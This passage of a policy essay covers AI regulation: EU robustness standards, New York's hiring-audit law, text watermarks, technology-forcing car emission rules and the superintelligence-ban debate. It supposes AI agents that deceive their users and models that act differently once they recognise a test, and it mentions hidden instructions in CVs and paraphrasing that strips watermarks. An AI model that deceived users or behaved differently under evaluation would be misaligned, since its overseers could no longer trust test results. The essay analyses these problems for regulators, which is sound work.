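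Cybersecurity is an exception. The draft standard reached its enquiry in May, after the Commission had found an earlier version inadequate, even though nobody has a defence that reliably stops determined attackers from manipulating a language model. According to its summary in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft offers criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security objective. A committee can write such criteria without knowing any measure that would meet them for a language model. A gap in the science may therefore delay a standard less than it weakens the assurance the standard can provide.

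### A pass mark or a procedure

Robustness shows what a standard would have to settle. Let A be a system's accuracy on ordinary inputs and A′ its accuracy after some disturbance. A pass mark would take the form

A − A′ ≤ t,

where t is the largest acceptable loss. Somebody has to choose the measure of accuracy, the disturbance and t.

Suppose a hiring tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of CVs. Agreement falls to 88% when the CVs contain spelling mistakes, 81% when they use an unfamiliar layout, and 35% when applicants hide instructions in the text. If t, the largest drop allowed, is 5 percentage points, the tool passes the first test and fails the other two. If a standard set t but let the provider choose the disturbance, the provider could test only spelling mistakes and the tool would pass.

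Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical systems to show why one test can't serve everybody. Researchers tested one system, which detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six kinds of deliberate attack. Another team trained the other system on X-rays from a Chinese hospital to detect tuberculosis, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams used the same measure of performance, but a system's resistance to attack is a poor guide to how well it works on a new population of patients, and a hospital might need to know about either.

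The planned standards mostly describe how to test. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, covers "methodology for the use of statistical methods". It is meant to help engineers select and apply such methods, so they could measure a network's robustness well and still not know whether it is sufficient.

JTC 21's own standards may be stricter, because the Commission wants verifiable requirements. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the accuracy standard's scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", not specific to any sector. The standard could still set numbers, but a single value of t for hiring tools, exam software and border checks would make little sense. It will more likely require providers to choose, justify and document their own tests and limits, which would in practice make Article 15's outcome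 duty largely a process duty.

Tamponi and colleagues would keep general standards for shared principles and add a standard for each field that lists the disturbances that matter there. This would stop the maker of the hiring tool from testing only for spelling mistakes. It would also mean many more standards to write for a committee that has struggled to finish one on robustness.

Better science would help standards bodies choose the disturbance, but not t, the largest loss of accuracy to allow. The Chinese standards committee TC260 set pass marks for chatbots without waiting for a theory of how safe a chatbot should be. JTC 21 could likewise set t at 5 percentage points now, but whether job applicants should have to accept that loss is a question of values.

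### Whether committees should decide

The best reason to defer to standards bodies is that legislators would write worse tests. Few members of a parliament could say which attacks on a tissue classifier are realistic, while JTC 21 can ask people who build and break such systems. A common standard also spares firms from guessing what each national authority will accept. Without one, Pouget expected slow and inconsistent case-by-case decisions. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has tried to fill the gap with its *Robustness guideline*, but the guide isn't binding and relies on the draft that JTC 21 has since split up.

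Another argument for using standards is that a committee can revise them without new legislation, but AI's record so far makes this less persuasive. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in just over eight months, while CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the high-risk duties more than three years after the Commission's request. The comparison is slightly unfair, because changing a date is easier than designing a test. Still, a committee this slow will struggle to keep up with attack methods that change every few months. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a public repository where providers could propose new tests between revisions. Someone independent would have to vet the entries, since providers would favour tests their own products pass.

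The main objection is that drafting technical standards involves value judgments. The bias standard, for example, covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, according to ETUC's February edition. Suppose an employer deliberately sets a hiring tool to favor people with unbroken careers, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. It is unclear whether that bias counts as intended. If it does, the standard would not address it, although discrimination law still might. A technical committee's decision about scope could therefore affect who gets a job interview.

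Pouget warned that CEN and CENELEC were industry-led and more used to physical safety than to human rights. But consumer groups, trade unions and small firms had representatives at JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission can also refuse to give a standard legal force. However, the national standards bodies hold the votes, drafts in progress are confidential, and copyright restricts access to the finished standards.

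In September 2025 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that AI standards are developed transparently and inclusively. A civil society group had complained that the standards bodies need not disclose certain information about participants (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). A few weeks later, CEN and CENELEC decided to use a small drafting group and hold fewer votes. Those measures may have been necessary to meet the deadlines, but they strengthen the objection.

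Legislators could instead leave only the design of tests to JTC 21 and set the acceptable error rates themselves, or at least require the Commission to publish and defend those rates. They wouldn't need to understand every test for uses such as hiring, where they mainly have to decide how many wrong rejections to allow.

Meanwhile, the people whom the high-risk rules are meant to protect have to wait, and some could wait well beyond December 2027. Cuatrecasas notes that systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A firm that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it largely unchanged without meeting the standards that caused the delay.

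## Compliance on paper without the ability

A provider can fully comply with a technical standard and still sell a system that works badly. Compliance theater means producing the visible signs of compliance without the ability or result that the law is meant to secure. The documents may all be accurate. For example, an employer can truthfully report that it has appointed a human overseer even if that person has to check 400 decisions an hour, which is too many to review properly.

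### Theater, partial compliance, avoidance and fraud

Suppose a law requires employers to test CV-ranking software for bias. An employer would be in honest partial compliance if it tested the software on its own applicants and reported that the result was uncertain because a third of them hadn't stated their sex. Giving up the software would be legal avoidance, and may be what the legislators hoped for. Inventing test results would be fraud. Compliance theater is harder to recognise. An employer might decide to keep the software whatever a test shows, then pay for a test on made-up applicants and publish the good result without explaining how little it proves.

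A compliance measure is theater if the firm doesn't state the limits of its method, the measure couldn't change any outcome, such as whether the firm keeps using the software, and an outsider couldn't find out if the measure failed. Outsiders can apply this test even though they rarely know what the firm intended.

Withholding information can have an innocent explanation. A bank may not disclose the weaknesses of its fraud filter because thieves could exploit them, but the filter still blocks fraudulent payments. Summaries of training data that name no websites are more suspicious, because rights holders can't find out what the developer left out.

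### How courts come to accept the form

In *Working Law* (2016), the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how empty measures can come to count as compliance. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Some of these measures helped workers, but others changed little, and Edelman called these symbolic compliance.

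As the policies and offices spread, personnel managers, lawyers and eventually judges came to see them as standard practice for a fair employer. Edelman and colleagues studied about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such procedures as evidence of fairness, without seriously examining whether they worked.

All this can happen without bad faith, and it is more likely when the required technology doesn't exist. A judge who doubts a grievance procedure can compare it with one that works. If no firm has a reliable method for doing what an AI law requires, the judge has no working example and may rely on common industry practice instead. EU law similarly presumes that a system that meets harmonised standards complies with the legal requirements those standards cover.

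### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* shows that compliance can be empty even when the technology exists. It regulates automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

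The law applies only if the software replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the department's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

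The audit is simple arithmetic. If the software advances 120 of 400 men and 63 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. Each group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 0.7. For software that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and for combinations of race and sex.

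A ratio of 0.7 is below the federal 80% rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer must publish the ratio but may keep using the software, unless another law forbids it.

The calculation is easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's auditing firm built software to do it, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). But an auditor also has to decide what data to use and what they mean. The rules leave much of this to the auditor, as well as how to get access to the software being audited (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

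### A missing notice proves nothing

A few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers, and that only 11 employers had published both.

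The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer might not use such software, or might not know about the law. It might believe the law doesn't cover its software, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and kept the result to itself, sent its notices by email, or posted everything where the students didn't look. Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

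When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Employers with bad results seem to have kept them private, although the sample was small and drawn mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates.

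### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports published up to November 2024. Its results are less favourable to the software: 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios. It also shows that some employers did publish unfavourable figures.

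The bigger problem was that in 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose the software advances 120 of 400 men and 84 of 300 women, for an impact ratio of 0.93, but another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were rejected women, the women's selection rate would be 84 out of 500, or 16.8%, and the ratio would fall to 0.56. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published results and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, but when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share was still 28%, far more than the audits reported.

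Other audits measured hardly anything. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had generated the candidates' scores with a random number function. About half of every group will then score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 and the audit will find no bias, whatever the real software does.

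An employer may also rely on an audit that pools records from many users of the same product, even if few or none of the records are its own. Two employers might set very different pass marks on the same software, so a pooled audit may provide little information about either employer.

### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025, the Comptroller concluded that this enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,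 which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consultancy that sells bias audits.

The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The department did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, although it could have.

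The department replied that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because the department seldom looked for violations and its few complaints came through a faulty hotline. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to fully investigating the violations the Comptroller had identified.

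This happened because employers could decide that the law did not cover them, auditors could use data that revealed nothing, and the department did not look closely. Bias audits are possible, and better technology would not have fixed these problems.

### Whether watermarking is symbolic

The technology for text watermarks is limited. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argued that watermarking was becoming a "box-checking exercise" and disputed three assumptions it found in laws and policies. The paper came out before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their text watermarks.

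The first assumption is that a watermark survives editing. The researchers generated five texts with a small Google model and a version of Google's SynthID watermark, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals but in none of the ten rewritten versions.

This experiment is too small to give a useful error rate, and its scores clustered near the threshold. One original passed with 0.5201 when it needed 0.52. The experiment also had no unmarked texts for comparison. GPT-4o chose the words of the new versions, so the loss of Google's mark was hardly surprising. OpenAI's own tests in 2026 are much better evidence for the same conclusion, because moderate editing made most of its watermarks undetectable. Nemecek and colleagues also objected that no law said how much editing a watermark must survive. The EU's Code of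 Practice still doesn't specify an amount.

The second assumption is that outsiders can check for the mark, and here the objection is now only partly right. The public still can't check text, but approved researchers can use the companies' detectors and measure how often those detectors fail. A company would therefore find it harder to hide a watermark that doesn't work.

The objection to the third assumption, that companies will cooperate voluntarily, is now largely out of date. It was always weaker for Europe than for the United States, because the AI Act's duty to mark content is binding. The passage on voluntary practice that the paper quotes from the Act is about ethical principles. The binding duty has also reduced the disadvantage of acting first, which Nemecek and colleagues listed among the industry's reasons to do little. In the United States, their objection remains strong for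 text, which California's law does not cover.

They also expected companies to announce watermarks for their reputations while keeping the technical details secret. OpenAI instead published figures that made its watermark look fragile. Its watermark is honest partial compliance because OpenAI states the method's limits, a correct detection can help a journalist trace a text, and approved outsiders can look for failures. Anthropic's account is harder to assess because it leaves out detection rates. A provider that published nothing about its watermark's performance and supplied a detector that missed most marked text would come close to compliance theater, even if it satisfied the Code.

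Nemecek and colleagues propose shared tests, independent audits and penalties. They concede that these measures would burden small firms and that people who modify open models could avoid them. Shared tests would help most, because companies could no longer choose test conditions that favor their watermarks. Independent audits are a less certain remedy, as New York found.

### What firms, auditors and regulators gain

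Firms want a safe harbour, an assurance that certain steps will protect them from liability. The EU's Code comes close to providing one, but New York's Local Law 144 does not. In Edelman's account, employers adopted procedures that helped them in court, whereas a New York employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a one in 50 chance of paying that, the expected cost of hiding a bad audit is about $11,000 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more than $11,000. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle federal claims that its software had rejected older applicants.

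Auditors want clients, and in New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool, though it may have failed some whose owners kept the audit private.

Wright and colleagues cite evidence from pollution control that this arrangement corrupts audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more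 truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

Regulators often lack the staff and the tests to challenge the reports they receive. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of New York's department told the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources when the law passed. Such an agency can check that a report exists much more easily than it can judge its contents. But the department also neglected expert help the city already had.

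### The case for imperfect paperwork

Some scholars think disclosure laws are worthwhile even when compliance is poor, because firms have to build expertise to comply at all and critics can use the resulting documents. Wright and colleagues accept this for Local Law 144 despite their findings. They think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it.

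Their direct evidence is thin, consisting mainly of employers who said they had stopped using such tools in New York. That doesn't show that hiring became fairer, because the people who took over may be more biased than the software. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* now requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

There is better evidence that paperwork helps later enforcement. The Comptroller could identify 17 potential violations only because companies had posted their audits. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data because the law makes auditors report how many applicants they left out. Readers can therefore find weaknesses even in a careless audit, if it contains figures and somebody keeps a copy. In New York, several employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. One employer withdrew a report with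 ratios below 0.8, but the report survives because other people had archived it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive run by the enforcing agency.

The city may now make more use of this record. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

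## Whether a law should require what nobody can yet do

New York could have enforced its hiring law better, because any auditor can calculate an impact ratio. Stricter enforcement achieves much less when no firm knows how to do what the law requires. A legislator who wants to impose such a duty anyway has to answer the old objection that a law nobody can obey is a bad law.

### Fuller's principle

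The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this objection in *The Morality of Law* (1964), which describes eight ways to fail at making law. One is to require conduct beyond the powers of the people who must obey. Others include keeping rules secret and letting them contradict one another. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A law is supposed to guide what people do, so they must be able to obey it.
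2. Nobody can obey a duty to do something for which no method exists.
3. Legislators should therefore not impose such a duty until a method exists.

A demand may guide people even if they can't fully meet it, and good teachers often ask for more than their pupils can manage. Fuller argued that law is different because a teacher can praise a pupil who falls short, while an official who finds a breach must either punish someone who did everything possible or overlook the breach. Punishing them is unjust, and overlooking the breach teaches people that they can ignore the law. Guha and colleagues similarly warn that AI rules written without regard to feasibility may become "window dressing". Fining a company is less unjust than jailing a person, but if all 20 firms in an industry are in breach, the regulator can choose which one to fine, and might choose the one that criticised it.

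A firm can often obey such a law by not using the technology, which weakens the claim that nobody can obey it. A bank whose model is too complex to explain can lend with a scorecard instead, as the CFPB's withdrawn Circular 2022-03 implied. Fuller similarly accepted that a rule making contractors pay for any damage from blasting, however careful they were, doesn't demand the impossible, because they know the rule before they decide to blast.

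This answer works only for firms that still have a choice. A developer that published its model's weights in 2024 can't withdraw the copies, so it could not obey a later law requiring every copy to be safe. Fuller's principle also applies when a duty takes effect, not when the law is passed, so legislators may set a duty for 2030 that nobody could meet today. The principle therefore rules out fewer AI laws than it first appears to. It forbids demands that are impossible in principle and duties that a firm can neither meet nor escape, but it allows a law that requires lenders to explain a model or stop using it. The US Congress faced a separate question with cars in 1970, which was whether society could accept firms stopping.

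### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Some legislators deliberately write technology-forcing rules, which present technology can't satisfy, to make industry develop something better. The best-known example concerns car exhaust. According to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, federal limits had followed existing technology, which improved slowly. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled the case.

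California already had reason to doubt carmakers' claims about what was feasible. Dexter (1979) recounts in *Case Study of the Innovation Process* that in March 1964 carmakers told the state they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical. Three were catalytic converters from outside suppliers, which pass exhaust over a material that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. In August the carmakers announced that they would have their own devices ready for the 1966 models.

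On the last day of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of model year 1975 emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Lawmakers knew that the technology to meet these requirements did not yet exist, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the emission-control industry's trade association. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the first two cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

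The Act let the EPA suspend these limits for one year, but only if a manufacturer showed that effective technology was not available. The agency also had to find that the industry had tried in good faith to meet the limits, that the public interest required a delay, and that a National Academy of Sciences study had not identified a solution.

Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all. The agency had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and nobody had driven any of them for 50,000 miles with a complete set of the planned controls. The EPA therefore predicted each car's final emissions by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For hydrocarbons from Fords, it used an average factor of 0.8, which meant the exhaust would get cleaner with age, while the Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.4 grams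 at 4,000 miles would pass with 0.32 grams under the EPA's factor and fail with 1 gram under the Academy's. For General Motors, the agency estimated how well a car without a converter would do if it had one that had been tested mainly on Fords.

International Harvester and the three big carmakers sued. In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA, because the companies had produced test results and the EPA had not shown that its predictions were reliable. The judges also compared the harm that each possible mistake would do. An unnecessary one-year delay would add little pollution, but wrongly refusing one could halt production in an industry on which one American job in seven depended. The court thought the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use its theoretical power to shut the industry down.

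An EPA official had argued that if nobody could meet the limits in 1975, the agency could relax them then. The court saw that this would punish whichever company had tried hardest. Ford was ahead of General Motors, and cleaner cars drove worse, so relaxing the limits late for General Motors would leave Ford with the less attractive product. The judges thought a planned "safety valve" would make it easier to keep the underlying rule strict.

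Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year, with conditions. His decision, reproduced in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), set interim national limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, about half of what 1974 cars were allowed to emit. Cars sold in California had to meet stricter limits, which in Ruckelshaus's judgement required converters on all of them. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce converters without risking their entire output. Because lead ruins the catalyst, the EPA also required unleaded petrol in cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes.

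Most new cars of model year 1975 had converters. The full limits took effect later because Congress and the EPA kept postponing them. According to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, the hydrocarbon limit finally applied in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams to 1 gram. Yet in 1976 a Volvo met the original limits for all three pollutants, using a "three-way" converter that a General Motors vice-president had dismissed a year earlier as "a theoretical possibility".

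### What made it work

The target was a number of grams per mile, which any laboratory with the right equipment could measure. A few large companies made most of the cars. The chemistry was known. Manufacturers already sold converters for other machines in the 1950s, and in 1957 the carmakers' own researchers had called them the most promising approach. A company that missed the limits could not legally sell its cars. The government would not have closed the whole industry, but a single company could not count on a rescue if its rivals complied.

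The procedure for granting delays also helped, because it gave the EPA a reason to hold public hearings and demand test results. Applicants for more time had to reveal how much progress they had made. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how regulators produced technical knowledge in this way.

In 1970 federal safety regulators ordered the same carmakers to fit automatic crash protection, such as airbags, starting in 1973, but the programme progressed unevenly. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how agencies implement such rules strongly affects the result. In earlier work, summarised by Lee and colleagues, they pointed out that the safety regulator could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA depended on Congress for long delays, so carmakers had more to gain from resisting the airbag rule. Lee and colleagues think this explanation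 neglects differences between the technologies themselves.

The table checks the main AI requirements against the same conditions.

| Requirement | Measurable target | Method to build on | Few firms | Credible penalty | Way to grant delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining decisions | Partly, since faithfulness has no agreed measure | Yes for scorecards, no for language models | No | GDPR fines, but weaker federal enforcement in the US | No |
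| Marking text | Yes, but the law sets no detection rate | Yes | A few large ones, plus makers of open models | Fines, still untested | Yes |
| Error-free and complete data | Often for errors, not for completeness | Yes, for errors | No | Fines once the duties begin | Yes, already used |
| Erasing a person from a model | Partly, through relearning attacks | Retraining, at great expense | Fairly few | Fines or deletion of the model | Informally, by accepting filters |
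| Recognising users in danger | Partly, since experts may label cases differently | Yes, with many false alarms | No | Daily penalties in New York, lawsuits in California | No |
| Locating exported chips | Yes | Yes, signal timing | Yes | The bill is not yet law | Yes, in the draft |
| Noticing deception by models | No | Only unreliable ones | Yes | Only for failing to report | No |
| Avoiding false statements about people | Yes, on test questions | Partly, through search and declining to answer | Fairly few | GDPR fines, but slow cases | No, but the duty covers only reasonable steps |
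| Resisting attack | Partly, by the effort needed to succeed | Only unreliable ones | No | Fines once the duties begin | Yes, already used |
| Effective human oversight | Yes, by planting known errors | Yes, such as lighter workloads | No | Fines once the duties begin | Yes, already used |

Tracking chips' location is the closest parallel to the case of the cars. Nvidia's private admission that tracking was feasible resembles the carmakers' reversal in 1964. Detecting deception is a poor candidate for technology forcing. There are few developers to supervise, but they and the state have no agreed way to measure progress.

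### Whether pressure produces inventions

The case for applying technology forcing to AI depends on three claims: that firms neglect safeguards that cost them money and mainly benefit others, that a strict duty changes this by making failure to comply more expensive than research, and that enough research will then produce a method.

The claim that developers will neglect a problem unless a law makes them work on it is only partly true of AI. Customers want systems that are accurate and resist attack, so developers would work on both without a law. They have less reason to work on watermarks, because the people who pay for a chatbot often don't want its text marked.

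A strict duty may also fail to change firms' behaviour if they expect the government to back down. Each company could then do little and hope that its rivals did the same, since the government is more likely to relax a rule that everyone breaks. A regulator can counter this by making delay conditional, as Ruckelshaus did. It can give more time only to companies that show progress, provided that it can measure progress.

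The weakest claim is that research will find a method. Defenders of technology forcing cite other successes. Lee and colleagues mention substitutes for ozone-damaging gases and equipment that removes sulphur from power-station smoke. But people remember the rules that worked, which makes the record look better than it is. With the cars, engineers already knew a reaction that removed the pollutants and had to build a cheap, durable and small device that used it. Nobody has an equivalent starting point for building a language model that no attacker can manipulate.

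### The test of text watermarks

Text watermarks weren't invented because of the AI Act, although the timing makes them look like a success for technology forcing. Guha and colleagues used them as an example of missing technology in 2024, and by late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced them. But Google had marked Gemini's text since 2024, and OpenAI had held back a working watermark for years.

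The EU law probably deserves credit for the method's wider use, since OpenAI's decision to mark ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU is hard to explain otherwise. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) accepts that the law prompted Anthropic's decision but considers the result harmful. It argues that deepfakes have not become the problem legislators feared, while people who use AI responsibly will now face accusations of cheating.

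Catalytic converters also existed before the law that made them common, but carmakers had to keep improving them until their cars met a numerical emissions limit. Article 50 sets no numerical standard and doesn't require anything that isn't technically feasible.

A technology-forcing version might require detectors to catch 90% of marked 200-word texts after an editor has changed a quarter of the words, with a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's detector caught 17% of edited texts in the company's own tests. To meet the requirement under the simplified scheme, with green and red lists that each depend on one preceding word, the software would have to choose green words about 73% of the time instead of 60%. It would have to override the model's word choices much more often, and in a passage with few possible wordings it could not do so without introducing errors. A legislator should find out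 whether the text can carry a stronger signal before requiring one.

### Keeping the product off the market

A legislator can also impose a duty without expecting anyone to meet it soon. On this view, a company whose product could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk must wait to release it until the company can show that the risk is acceptable.

The most sweeping proposal of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports developing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence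 Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, covers the main disagreements. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI policy.

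Ball questioned the need for approval before release, since companies that behave recklessly already have to pay for the harm they cause. But he conceded that this liability is inadequate in the worst cases. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the lawsuits would bankrupt the developer and leave most victims uncompensated.

Ball's stronger objection was that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific statements about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, not for proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such a list for a system that does almost everything. Tegmark replied that regulators ask for acceptable risk, not proof. Before building a nuclear reactor, he said, a company must calculate that the reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also signed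 the statement, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he says he doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe.

In Tegmark's reactor example, engineers estimate the risk of a disaster by combining the failure rates of the reactor's parts, so they don't have to watch it for 10,000 years. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, and each of two independent cooling systems fails in one such fault out of 100, both fail during a fault about once in 100,000 years. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and its developer can't rely on tests alone if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. A regulator could still set a limit for AI of one disaster in 10,000 years, but no company would know how to show that it had met the limit.

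This is why critics call the proposal a ban under another name. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The condition worried him because he did not see how safety research could proceed if nobody could build the systems it had to study. He also feared that governments would let one approved group do the work, giving it a dangerous monopoly.

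Supporters answer that drug and aircraft approval work the same way. Tegmark cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but wrongly said that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It harmed about 10,000 babies in all. Most were born elsewhere because an American regulator had found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his own version did.

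The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug company may make a new compound and study it in a laboratory, then in closely supervised trials, before it has permission to sell it, whereas the statement would prohibit development itself. Its supporters can reply that an uncontrollable system might cause harm before anyone sells it, which is a good reason to be stricter than drug law. But a drug company knows which trials to run, and nobody can yet describe the trial that a superintelligence would have to pass. Until someone can, the statement amounts to a ban of unknown length. Its supporters need to defend it as one, and they may be able to if the danger is as great as they believe.

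Under most existing AI duties, people lose far less when a product is withheld. An employer that can't explain its hiring model can have people read the CVs instead, and it has to stop using the model only for hiring.

### Two laws with the same words

Suppose two countries pass the same law, which from 2030 bans companies from selling any AI agent that deceives its users in more than one task in 10,000.

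In the first country, specialists agree on what counts as deception, and agents can't distinguish tests from real work. The best agent deceived its users in 80 tasks out of 10,000 in 2027 and in 20 a year later. A company that reaches the target can support its claim by showing that its agent completed about 30,000 representative test tasks without deception. If the company needs another year, the regulator can compare its progress with that of its rivals. Someone who follows Fuller can accept this law, since companies know what they must do and can stay out of the market until they have done it. Defenders of technology forcing have a measurable target, and those who would withhold unsafe products can estimate how long the wait will be.

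In the second country, specialists disagree about which answers are deceptive, and AI agents can tell that most tests are tests. A company that has spent a billion dollars on honesty and one that has spent nothing can both report no deception in 30,000 tasks. The regulator can accept both reports, which rewards the company that spent nothing, or reject both, which bans the product.

Followers of Fuller would object that companies can't tell whether they are obeying, even though they could avoid a breach by selling nothing. They would change the law to require something observable, such as a minimum amount of monitoring. Defenders of technology forcing would keep the duty only if they had reason to think it would lead companies to develop a better test, and public research might produce one sooner. Those who would withhold the product could support the duty even if they expected no better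 test. Their case depends on how much harm an undetected deception could do and what people would lose by going without the agent, so it is weak for an agent that books restaurants and much stronger for one that controls a power grid.
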